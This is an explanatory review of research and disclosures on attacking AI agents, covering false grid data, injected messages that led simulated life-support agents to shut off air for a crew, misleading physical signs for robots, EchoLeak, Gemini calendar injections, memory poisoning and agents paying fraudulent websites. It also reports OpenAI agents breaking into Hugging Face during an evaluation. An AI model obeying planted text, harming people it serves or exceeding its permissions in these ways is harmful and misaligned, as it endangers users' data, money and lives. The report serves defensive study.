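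Xia's attacker controls the data that the solar systems report and knows the operator's model, but can't alter the substation's instruments or the customers' smart meters. Local networks have few instruments, so the operator relies on demand forecasts that are typically off by 30%. Since few other measurements could contradict the solar data, an attacker can shift the estimated voltage while hardly changing the residual. This is close to the undetectable false data that Liu, Ning and Reiter described for larger grids. In a typical attack, no reported voltage moved by much more than half a percent.

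The attack led the ordinary gate to approve 95% of the unsafe requests in this test, even though the gate included the standard residual tests. Without the attack, the gate would have rejected 99% of them.

A stricter voltage limit worked poorly. Lowering the limit by 0.5% still let through 71% of the unsafe requests and refused half of the safe ones, while lowering it by 1% let through 22% and refused every safe request. Asking the solar systems to report again barely helped, and 94% of the unsafe requests still got through, because the attacker could send the same false values twice.

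### Using independent meters

The gate that Xia proposes reads up to four smart meters near the solar systems that made the request. An example with invented numbers shows why the way it uses those readings matters. Suppose the normal voltage is 240 volts and the limit is 252. The true voltage is 250, and granting the request would raise it to 252.5, which is unsafe. But false solar data has lowered the estimated voltage to 249, so the predicted voltage is 251.5 and the ordinary gate approves the request.

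A smart meter on the same line reads 250 volts. That differs from the estimate by only 1 volt, which could easily be ordinary meter error. But if the gate discards the estimate and adds the predicted rise to the meter's reading, it gets 252.5 volts and refuses the request. In the experiment, a gate that only compared the meters with the estimate approved 58% of unsafe requests. A version that recalculated the result from the meters, then tried part of the request to see how the voltage responded, approved 3.1%.

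It also refused 22% of the safe requests, because a meter that reads slightly high can put the calculated result of a safe request over the limit. Xia chose requests close to the limit, and all the safe ones were within 1% of it. The recalculation alone refused more than half of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those furthest from it. A real operator would probably see fewer unnecessary refusals, depending on how often requests come that close to the limit.

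Xia also tested feeding the four meter readings into the state estimate with all the other data. At settings meant to make both methods refuse the same share of safe requests, the estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the recalculation. The estimation software computes a compromise among all its readings, so the false solar data cancelled most of the correction from the meters. Giving the solar data much less weight reduced unsafe approvals to about 10%, but this requires the operator to know in advance which source to distrust. The estimate did better than the recalculation when the attacker controlled only the data from the group making the request.

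These attacks had targeted the ordinary gate. Xia next let the attacker adapt to each gate, and at first the new gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. It took the voltage from independent meters but predicted the voltage rise from the output that the solar systems reported, so false reports could make the rise look small. Xia then changed the prediction to start from the caps that the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't alter. With this change, the best adapted attack got 20% of 143 new unsafe requests past the gate, compared with 78% for the estimate that included the meter readings.

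The 3.1% is therefore the rate against an attacker who hasn't studied the gate, and 20% is a better estimate for one who has. The 20% comes from a search through 18 prepared attacks per request, so a different search might get more requests past the gate. Most of the approved violations were slight, though. Among the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the adapted attacks got only 1.7% past the gate.

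### Claude agents on the same network

Xia also put three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) in charge of the requests. The models had tools to estimate the state of the feeder, predict the effect of a request, read smart meters and try out part of a request. Each tool labelled its output with the source of the data. Xia expected the models to fail much as the ordinary gate had, because they worked from the same estimate.

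Instead, the agents mostly checked the estimate without being told how. With no gate in place, they read smart meters in 89 to 100% of episodes. When the meters showed more than the estimate, the agents reduced the request, refused it or referred it to a person. In the tests where false solar data was the only attack, none of the 174 unsafe requests led to a violation, whereas a simple script that trusted the estimate approved all of them. This is weaker evidence than 174 different situations would provide, because Xia gave the same 29 physical situations to three models under two versions of the attack.

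The agents did much better here than in the experiments with false search results, where GPT-5 barely searched any further after reading a false article. The Claude models are newer, but the set-up probably helped too, because it gave the agents three things that an agent on the open web seldom has together: a source that the attacker couldn't reach, a label that identified it, and a question that they could answer directly from it.

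A planted note that discouraged checking caused a few failures. Each model faced 29 unsafe requests with the note. Haiku approved two without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, but none at the point where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. The independent-meter gate would have blocked all three approvals, since its decisions don't depend on notes.

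The agents' caution also led them to withhold power when requests were safe and the data was true. In these cases they released only 68 to 76% of the requested power, compared with 96% for the gate combined with the script that trusted everything.

### Wrong labels in the network records

Errors in the operator's records were harder to deal with than the planted note, and they require no attacker. Power networks use three sets of wires, called phases, and a small solar system usually connects to one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wires. The smart meters' labels come from the same records, so the operator may also check the wrong meter and mistake a correct reading from one phase for a reading from another.

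With wrong phase labels, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests, while the independent-meter gate approved 12%. Much of the improvement came from trying part of the request first, which can reveal that the voltage isn't responding as predicted. Often, however, a trial small enough to be safe was too small to distinguish the gap between predicted and actual voltage from measurement noise.

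The agents missed some of these errors too. On 23 unsafe requests with wrong labels, Haiku caused four violations, Sonnet one and Opus none. When Xia added a written checking procedure to their instructions, Haiku caused one, Sonnet four and Opus two, but these changes could easily be due to chance. Applying the gate to the agents' original 69 decisions left one violation.

In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate themselves as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate's approval compulsory didn't reduce violations. Haiku caused 10 violations in 164 unsafe requests when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet caused 11 and 14, respectively. Nearly all of these violations involved wrong phase labels, which the gate couldn't detect, so it approved the requests.

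### A lunar habitat with true sensors

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) reverses these conditions by keeping all the sensors accurate and letting the attacker control only text. The agent runs the life-support systems of a simulated lunar habitat, based on a simulator that originated in NASA research, and its standing duty is to keep a crew of four alive. It works for up to 24 four-hour shifts and must read a communications channel during each one. From the seventh shift, the attacker's messages arrive on that channel, attached to true data.

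The attacker can't operate any equipment. If the agent turns off carbon-dioxide removal or oxygen generation, it can see the air getting worse and turn the equipment back on at any time.

The messages make false claims about the agent's situation and argue that keeping the crew alive isn't its job. They name equipment only near the end. In 70 of the 90 lethal-attack episodes in which an agent shut down life support, it did so before the messages named any equipment. A filter looking for dangerous commands would have found none before the shutdown in those episodes, because the agent worked out the harmful action itself. The attack therefore falls between a planted instruction and a false fact. Habdank calls it prompt injection and also places it in Franklin and colleagues' class of semantic manipulation.

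Habdank ran 893 episodes and kept 720 after an automated review removed incomplete runs and other technical failures. The whole crew died in 35 of the 720, but that proportion is misleading as a death rate because many of the episodes contained no attack or only a harmless request. The main results include 288 episodes with a lethal attack, of which 90 had a shutdown and 30 ended with the whole crew dead. The other five episodes in which the whole crew died came from a variant that began with the same arguments but then asked only for a harmless change in procedure. In 38 full-length episodes without an attack, no agent shut down life support.

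### The label on the channel

The agent's instructions described the channel in one of four ways: as the source of the agent's own assignment, as messages from a peer, as unverified text that was not an order, or as text that the agent should judge for itself. The attacker's text didn't depend on which description the agent received.

| Model | Shutdowns, channel described as the agent's assignment | Peer messages | Agent to judge | Unverified text | Episodes in which the whole crew died |
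|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 32 of 33 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | Not tested | 0 of 24 | Not tested | 0 |

These totals combine different attack scripts and two versions of the instructions, so small differences between cells mean little, but the effect of the label is too large to dismiss. Grok 4.7 shut down life support every time its instructions labeled the channel as its assignment, and never when they labeled the same text as a peer message.

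The operator of the agents in the first column had told them both to keep the crew alive and to accept the channel as their assignment, without saying which took priority. A sensible agent should have been able to tell that the operator was very unlikely to have meant the channel to override the crew's survival, though one could argue that the agents were following their rules. It is safer to remove the ambiguity, and Habdank recommends deciding outside the model which channels may change a duty that lives depend on.

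In 39 of its 48 lethal-attack episodes with a shutdown, GPT-5.6 turned the equipment back on at least once. It did so more often when carbon dioxide was high, and sometimes it then switched the equipment off again. The two Grok models reversed a shutdown in only one of 36 episodes.

### Newer models and selected attacks

The largest difference between generations was in OpenAI's models. When the channel was described as the agent's assignment, GPT-5.6 shut down life support in 16 of 17 episodes and GPT-6 in 1 of 33, with the same instructions and attack script. On the less trusted channels, the attack worked less often against Grok 4.7 than against Grok 4.6, though the difference could be due to chance. Grok 4.7 did no better than Grok 4.6 on the trusted channel. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5 did not shut down life support in any of its 13 episodes, while the older and smaller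 Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5 of 10.

Habdank went through nine versions of the attack scripts, testing them mainly against Grok, and kept those that most often caused shutdowns. The main comparisons then used whichever script had worked against each model family. These figures therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary malicious message would succeed, and differences between companies' results partly reflect differences between the scripts.

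The selection also makes GPT-6's good result harder to interpret, because nobody adapted the attack to GPT-6. GPT-5.6 usually restored life support under the script that GPT-6 faced. Under three other scripts, with different instructions, one variant of GPT-5.6 left life support off until the end of the episode in 15 of 16 episodes with the trusted label. Habdank didn't try those scripts on GPT-6.

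To test whether the agents gave human life special weight, Habdank also sent similar messages asking them to skip a redundant check, which would harm nobody. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one. With the trusted label, GPT-5.6 ended at least one shift with life support off in 13 of 17 episodes, but skipped the check in only 5 of 17.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 values a procedure above four lives, because the agent could check the harmless request against its own instructions and see that the request was wrong, but couldn't verify some of the claims in the lethal messages. Habdank had also spent longer refining the lethal scripts. The comparison gives no information about how models that refused both requests weigh human life.

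Some agents may also have realised that nobody was in danger. In 54 of 72 episodes, Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation in its recorded reasoning before the attack began. One of the scripts described the mission as a rehearsal, which was closer to the truth than the agent's official instructions. Suspecting a test could make an agent behave better or worse than it would with real people, so the results could be biased in either direction. No reasoning records exist for GPT-5.6, so nobody can check whether GPT-6's improvement came partly from recognising the test.

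### Why the two studies point in different directions

Xia's agents mostly recognized false readings, while many of Habdank's acted against accurate ones, most likely because the attacks raised different questions. An agent can check a voltage with a meter, but no measurement settles whether it is still responsible for four people. Habdank's agents could see that the air was getting worse, so extra sensors wouldn't have helped those that no longer considered it their problem.

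The agents had some evidence against the messages. If another station had taken over life support, as one script claimed, its actions would have appeared in the habitat's data. Habdank suggests that agents would be safer if they checked claims about their own situation against their instruments. Xia's agents did this with the voltage estimate, but their tools made the comparison easy.

The two studies' results agree better once the planted note is included. On the power network, agents with independent meters and no written procedure committed no violations when faced with false readings alone, and the few failures came after a hostile message. In both studies, agents resisted false data about the world better than text that changed what they thought they had to do.

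The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to readings and text. No model appears in both. Xia tested only Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 5 also resisted Habdank's messages. Habdank's messages went through many rounds of selection, while Xia's note was a single sentence and the false solar data targeted the gates, not the agents. An experiment that put equal effort into both attacks on the same agent might find a smaller difference or none.

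The right gate depends on which channel is compromised. In the habitat, even a simple gate that refused to cut off life support while people were aboard would have prevented these shutdowns, because the sensor readings it relied on were true. On the power network, a gate that relied on the same evidence as the agent gave almost no protection.

### A team in a nuclear control room

In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five agents ran a simulated nuclear power plant in the roles of a control-room crew, including a supervisor and an independent safety adviser. Attackers could only send messages, posing, for example, as a regulator or a supplier. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

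Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four teams, each built on a different small or mid-sized model. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the attacks succeeded against each team. Fifty attacks defeated at least one team, but none defeated all four, so a panel of the four that required unanimous approval would have blocked every attack. They present this as a best case, since an attacker could adapt to the panel. Different models also wouldn't provide independent evidence if a false reading reached all of them.

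Replayed attacks can rank models' safety incorrectly. In the replay, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Haiku 4.5 (8.7%) than against GPT-5.4-mini (11.4%). In a separate test with new attacks generated for each team, the order reversed, with success rates of 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.7% against GPT-5.4-mini.

Extra protections didn't always help. With the plant running normally and ten guardrails switched on, adding the safety adviser cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Claude adviser approved many of the requests that the GPT adviser vetoed. An adviser built on the same model as the rest of the team is a doubtful safeguard, although the sharpest differences come from one configuration that the researchers ran with a single random seed and need repeating.

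### Physical signs that mislead robots

A robot with a camera can read text, so an attacker can plant an instruction on a piece of paper. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace with various printed notes in view and asked three models what the arm should do, without ever moving the arm. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Covering all text in the image stopped every attack, but it would also stop a parcel-sorting robot from reading the labels it needs.

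In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, extended the attack to a small robot car. The team's leaders include Alvaro Cardenas, who also worked on Huang and colleagues' study of hijacked air conditioners. The researchers placed an obstacle in front of the car and put up signs meant to make it drive on. With the signs, GPT-4o gave the dangerous command in about 88 to 92% of trials, and InternVL, an open model, did so in 42 to 54%. Without a sign, the rates were 4% and 17%. In one case, GPT-4o's output mentioned a possible crash but still told the car to proceed.

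In a simulated emergency landing, a drone always chose the safer of two roofs until the researchers put a misleading sign on the other. It then chose the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), the team plans to look for ways to authenticate written instructions. Burbano and colleagues doubt this would be enough on a public street, where a vehicle has to respond to road workers it cannot identify.

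Ignoring all signs would be dangerous too. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models with both useful warnings and misleading text. The models either neglected warnings or followed harmful signs, and six existing defences made them miss many useful warnings. A new defence that separates reading a scene from deciding what to do kept more than 95% of the useful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. Chang and colleagues designed both the defence and the test, so other researchers still need to try attacking the defence.

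### What the simulations leave out

The simulated habitat had no separate safety system, and its crew couldn't repair anything, overrule the agent or leave. In a real habitat, people would presumably notice that the air scrubbers had stopped. The simulated deaths show what an agent with sole control might do, but a well-designed plant wouldn't give it sole control. NRT-Bench requires approval for serious actions, but a fixed set of rules replaces the human approver. A real supervisor might notice something odd about a request, or might approve it out of habit.

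"Unsafe" also means very different things in the two main studies. On Xia's network, it means that the voltage exceeds the permitted range by 0.05% to 1.5% of its normal value. Customers might not notice an excursion that small, and a brief one wouldn't necessarily damage anything. Xia also treats each request as instantaneous, although reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, and cloud cover and demand can change in that time.

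Physical details matter more for robots. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, and that small errors can grow as a machine repeatedly senses and acts. A test with still photographs can't measure either effect. NRT-Bench updates its plant after every action, but the plant is an abstract text model that doesn't reproduce the physics of a reactor.

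As on the physical testbeds, the attackers start with access that a real attacker would have to obtain. Xia's attacker controls the data from every solar power system on the network and knows the operator's model. Habdank's attacker already has a channel that the agent must read. Putting a sign beside a road is much easier than getting such access, but the robot-car team could refine its signs on the same models that the car used.

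## Flaws and attacks found in deployed language agents

The developer of a commercial product determines what an attacker can reach, sometimes without realising it, whereas in a simulation the researchers choose. Outsiders can test a product to find out what is reachable, and since 2025 they have found many ways to misuse the language agents that companies sell.

In reports of these findings, "real-world attack" can often mean a flaw that researchers demonstrated on their own accounts, hostile text that somebody put where agents might read it, or harm to an identified victim. Public evidence of flaws demonstrated by researchers is plentiful. There is also a fair amount of evidence of planted hostile text, but very little of harm to identified victims.

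### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the company's emails and files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attacker had no access to Copilot but could email the employee, as anyone with the address can. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. When the employee later asked an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the hostile email along with genuine documents, followed the instructions in it, and produced an answer that caused confidential information to be sent to the attacker's server.

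This is called a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to the email. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, but the email got past it.

Microsoft finished repairing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces the one-sentence public description in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025): command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

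Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while it is rated 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores reflect how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage that could do, but don't show whether anyone has done so. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

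Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" a prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. The product was real, but the theft they describe was a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft's assurance deserves some weight because Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to look for signs of misuse, though outsiders can't check its search.

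### A boiler switched on by a calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The assistants could read all of these, control home devices and open other apps on the user's phone. An attacker only had to send the user an invitation containing an instruction for the assistant. When the user later asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the invitation and could follow the instruction.

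The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios, using only their own accounts. In some, the assistant opened the windows of an apartment or switched on its boiler. In others, it deleted calendar events, revealed the user's location or started streaming video of the user through Zoom.

The boiler example links this research to the industrial cases because a stranger's text set off physical equipment. The boiler received a genuine command from an assistant that had permission to send it, much as the Ukrainian circuit breakers received genuine commands from the control room.

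Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. It then required more confirmations from users before sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links and improved its detection of planted instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. It may have meant that nobody had used them against the public.

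Nassi and colleagues rate 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risks. The rating combines the possible harm with a "likelihood" score, which averages six measures of how practical the attack is, such as the equipment, expertise and preparation time it takes. The score doesn't measure how often attacks happen, so an attack that anyone could carry out with a laptop can score highly even if nobody has tried it. The researchers estimate that mitigations could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

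Google, like OpenAI, doesn't expect a permanent solution to prompt injection (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). New flaws have continued to appear. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a flaw, since patched, that let crafted content bypass restrictions in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and extract chat data.

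### The disclosures of July 2026

Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) argues that four pieces of research published within about ten days in July revealed the same flaw. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes that flaw as a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. It lists the subjects of the four pieces as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to outside services, memory poisoning and forged clicks in browser extensions, though Claude for Chrome and the forged clicks seem to overlap.

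The ChatGPT flaw was probably one that Adversa AI describes elsewhere in its list. A single phishing link could create an attacker-controlled agent that could use the victim's connectors without asking for approval. The attacker gained a new agent instead of deceiving an existing one.

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in a browser where the user is already signed in to other services. Manifold Security found that another extension could fake a click to start some of its built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attacker couldn't write new instructions, because Anthropic had limited such requests to nine fixed tasks after an earlier flaw. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned approvals off, the task ran without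 approval.

Manifold classified the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but it more closely resembles the attack at Maroochy, where pumping stations accepted any message with a valid station number. Claude received a legitimate request that appeared to come from its user, so training it to ignore commands in web pages wouldn't have helped. The flaw was in the extension and didn't depend on which Claude model the user had chosen.

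Manifold reported the problem to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day but closed the report, saying that an earlier one already covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found the flaw still there. As of 14 July, it had found no patch or advisory from Anthropic and no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The attack is much harder to start than one that only requires sending an email, because the victim must already have a malicious extension with access to Claude's website.

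The memory attack appears to be the one described in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It targeted personal assistants, such as OpenClaw, that keep notes from one session to the next. The attacker could send the user only one email and received no feedback. The assistant was allowed to read the inbox and update its own notes, and the attacker used the email to try to make it record something false about the user or the world.

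The attack counted as a success only if the assistant stored the false memory, did not mention it in its reply to the user and later acted on it in a new session. This happened in 49 of 56 test cases with OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 with another agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used a real email system, but the cases came from a benchmark they had built. They report that the attack still worked against several kinds of defence.

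An ordinary patch is unlikely to solve the problem, because no single programming error explains these results and a useful assistant has to remember some of what it reads in emails, such as a changed meeting time. The attack also combines a planted instruction, which gets the assistant to save a false fact in its notes, with the false fact itself, which leads the assistant to cause harm later, when the email is no longer in view.

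Adversa AI's list of further disclosures from July includes one about Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon's cloud business. Researchers at Intezer showed that an attacker could alter the agent itself through its environment. Text hidden on a web page could make Kiro change its own configuration and connect to a server under the attacker's control, with the developer's privileges. The flaw received a CVE entry on 22 July, and a new version of Kiro fixes it.

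### Instructions planted on the public web

Researchers can also search for instructions that other people have planted. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 suspicious phrases, then reviewed the matches by hand, partly in groups. More than half of the matches were harmless, for instance because they came from tutorials or articles about prompt injection.

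That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They came from only 285 of the 24.8 million sites. Two other search services brought the total to about 15,400 instructions, 95% of which were copies or variants of 54 templates.

In the Common Crawl sample, most of the instructions came from the people who ran the sites:

| Who planted the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Sites |
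|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone publishing on the site, such as an employer with a job advertisement | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for instance in a comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Many of these operators were defending their sites rather than attacking anyone. Across all the sources, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify automated visitors, and about 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to the model to return random numbers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, starts its report on prompt injection with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted there.

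Khodayari and colleagues tested the instructions in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are for the crude instructions that people had published, so a careful attacker could succeed more often.

In April 2026, Google reported similar searches of several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the results and had people check what remained. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and messages meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of instructions were written to steal data, and some were written to make an agent delete its user's files. Google saw little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had published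 in 2025.

Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the number was small, one person with several websites could have caused the increase.

Both searches covered public pages and left out inboxes and calendars, where EchoLeak and the Gemini attacks arrived. Google also notes that the archive contains little social media. Searching for suspicious phrases also misses false facts, so the public web could contain many more false facts than planted instructions.

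Microsoft (2026) looked at links in email traffic and found businesses trying to influence AI assistants' memories. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft describes, the request also included an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts in 60 days and thinks the technique is already widespread. This count doesn't measure how many people clicked or received worse recommendations afterwards.

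### Websites that ask agents for money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in mid-2026, describes two campaigns that provide the clearest evidence of criminal intent. In the first, a website posed as software documentation. Hidden text told visiting agents that they had to buy a licence for about $3 to fix an error, and the site accepted cards and cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked it to other websites through ten code repositories. The second imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to persuade agents that the fake site was the official one.

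Zscaler tested both sites on an agent that could run on any of 26 models. Four models made the payment on the first site: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. The test used no real money, and Zscaler had deliberately given the agent no spending limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the second site, a fake, in one of the set-ups. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the official site for comparison.

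It is unclear whether any agent outside the laboratory paid. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount the website requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier schemes. Agents could still have paid by card, which the wallet wouldn't show. The site also displayed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right amount wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

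Summaries of a report like this can claim losses that the report doesn't show. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". The monitor labels that text as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report doesn't identify any such losses. Zscaler makes this kind of error more likely by describing its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact".

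Criminals have also begun to sell tools for these attacks. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint saw people developing and advertising them on closed criminal forums. Some sellers offered them by subscription. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully.

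### Harm to identified victims

None of these disclosures and scans identifies a person or company that lost money or data because an attacker manipulated a language agent's environment. There may still be victims who kept quiet or never noticed, and other investigators may have documented cases.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Adversa AI lists an analysis of the break-in that covers more than 17,000 logged actions. This well-known case has an identified victim, but no outside attacker had planted instructions or false facts to cause it. It therefore shows how much damage such agents can do, but not that someone can cause that damage by changing what the agents read.

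### Why the industrial record looks so different

Researchers found most of the recorded flaws in language agents by looking for them, and they told the vendor and waited for a repair before publishing. The public therefore hears about many of these flaws after the most obvious danger has passed. Most records of industrial attacks instead begin with a failure, such as a turbine stopping or homes losing heating, which the owner, a government agency or a security company then investigates. The public may hear about such an attack only because the defences failed.

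The two fields also count different things. Ginter and colleagues counted 57 attacks with physical consequences in 2025, and their criteria would exclude EchoLeak and the Gemini demonstrations. Industrial counts would be much larger if they included demonstrations, such as the 36 or more attacks that researchers launched on the SWaT water plant in four days.

Demonstrations are also far easier to run on language agents. Nassi and colleagues needed only their own Google accounts and some home devices, whereas few water companies would let researchers try to overflow a working reservoir. Researchers who publish can also gain professional recognition and rewards from vendors. Several of the companies that report these attacks, including Zscaler and Proofpoint, sell protection against them. The flaws are still real, but all this helps explain why so many are reported.

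Confirmed harm might be scarce because attackers have easier options, as intruders in industrial plants do. A criminal who wants a password or a payment can still deceive a person directly, and the fake software site tried to deceive people as well as agents. Google adds that planted instructions used to seem exotic and that the AI systems they reached often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and criminals automate their work.

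Another possibility is that successful attacks leave little to notice. Data theft is harder to spot than an overflowing tank because the original file stays in its folder. In ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, a hostile email made the agent send private information from the user's Gmail to the attacker. The data could leave from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring of its computers might show no trace. The false-memory attack was designed not to show up in the assistant's replies, and a $3 charge could easily pass as a routine expense.

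Even a victim who notices the damage may blame the model, because language agents also misread pages and buy the wrong things without any attacker. The managers of the smaller Polish heat plant first mistook an intrusion for a contractor's error. A user who finds one strange purchase has less reason to investigate than the plant's managers did, and may not have a record of the page the agent read.

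Most of the instructions found in the web scans were crude and few models obeyed them, which is some evidence that serious attacks were still uncommon in early 2026. The scans provide no such evidence about email and calendar invitations, which were used in some of the most effective demonstrations. The companies that run the agents could search their own records for attacks through those routes and publish what they find. Microsoft did this in part with its statement about EchoLeak, but the statement covers only one flaw, and outsiders cannot judge from it how thorough the search was.

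## Defence in depth in plants and in language agents

Every protection described so far lets some attacks through, and an attacker who studies a protection can usually get more attacks past it. Engineers therefore combine several protections so that the failure of one doesn't by itself lead to harm. They call this *defence in depth*, and security agencies now recommend it for language agents too.

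### Two barriers that each miss one attack in ten

Suppose two barriers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the second misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, so only 1% get past both. More generally,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If attacks that get past the first barrier are also hard for the second, and it misses half of them, 5% of all attacks get through. If both barriers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second barrier adds nothing. Testing the barriers separately would show a 10% miss rate for each in all three cases, so only a joint test can distinguish the cases.

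The simplest cause of joint failure is a shared sensor. The tank's PLC and safety system read the same gauge, and Xia's ordinary gate relied on the same estimate as the agent. Shared access can also cause joint failure, as when the attackers who used Triton reached the safety controllers from an engineer's workstation. Two language models may also share a weakness, especially if they are copies of one model.

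Failures can also be close to independent. In the simulated nuclear control room, four teams built on different models each lost to 8.7% to 12.1% of the 149 recorded attacks. Fifty attacks defeated at least one team, compared with roughly 45 to 60 expected if failures were independent and at most about 18 if they overlapped completely. But nobody had designed those attacks to defeat all four models.

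The calculation is much less reassuring if the attacker can practise. If 10 of 1,000 possible attacks get past both barriers, an attack chosen at random succeeds 1% of the time. But an attacker who tries attacks on a copy of the system until one works, then uses it on the real target, may succeed nearly every time.

### Separate networks and separate safety systems

The outermost layer in most plants is network separation, which keeps an intruder in the office computers away from the controllers. NIST, the American standards institute, recommends in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3, 2023) that no traffic pass directly between the office and control networks. Firewalls can create a buffer zone between them, or a one-way gateway can let data out of the control network and nothing in.

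The Norwegian dam and the small hydroelectric plant at Tczew apparently lacked network separation, since intruders reached their controls from the internet. Separation failed less obviously at the smaller Polish heat plant, which shared a private mobile network with the wind farm the intruder came from. Separation also doesn't stop attacks that use ice on a sensor or counterfeit satellite signals, because those attacks don't use the plant's network.

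A safety instrumented system should still work when the main controller is acting on false readings. For the water tank, it might have its own level switch at 900 mm, its own wiring and its own way to cut power to the pump. The PLC could then read 500 mm indefinitely without causing an overflow. The international standard IEC 61508 grades such systems by how often they fail when needed, from less than one time in ten for the lowest grade to less than one in 1,000 for the third of its four grades. Those figures cover faults, not the chance that an intruder will disable the system before causing the emergency.

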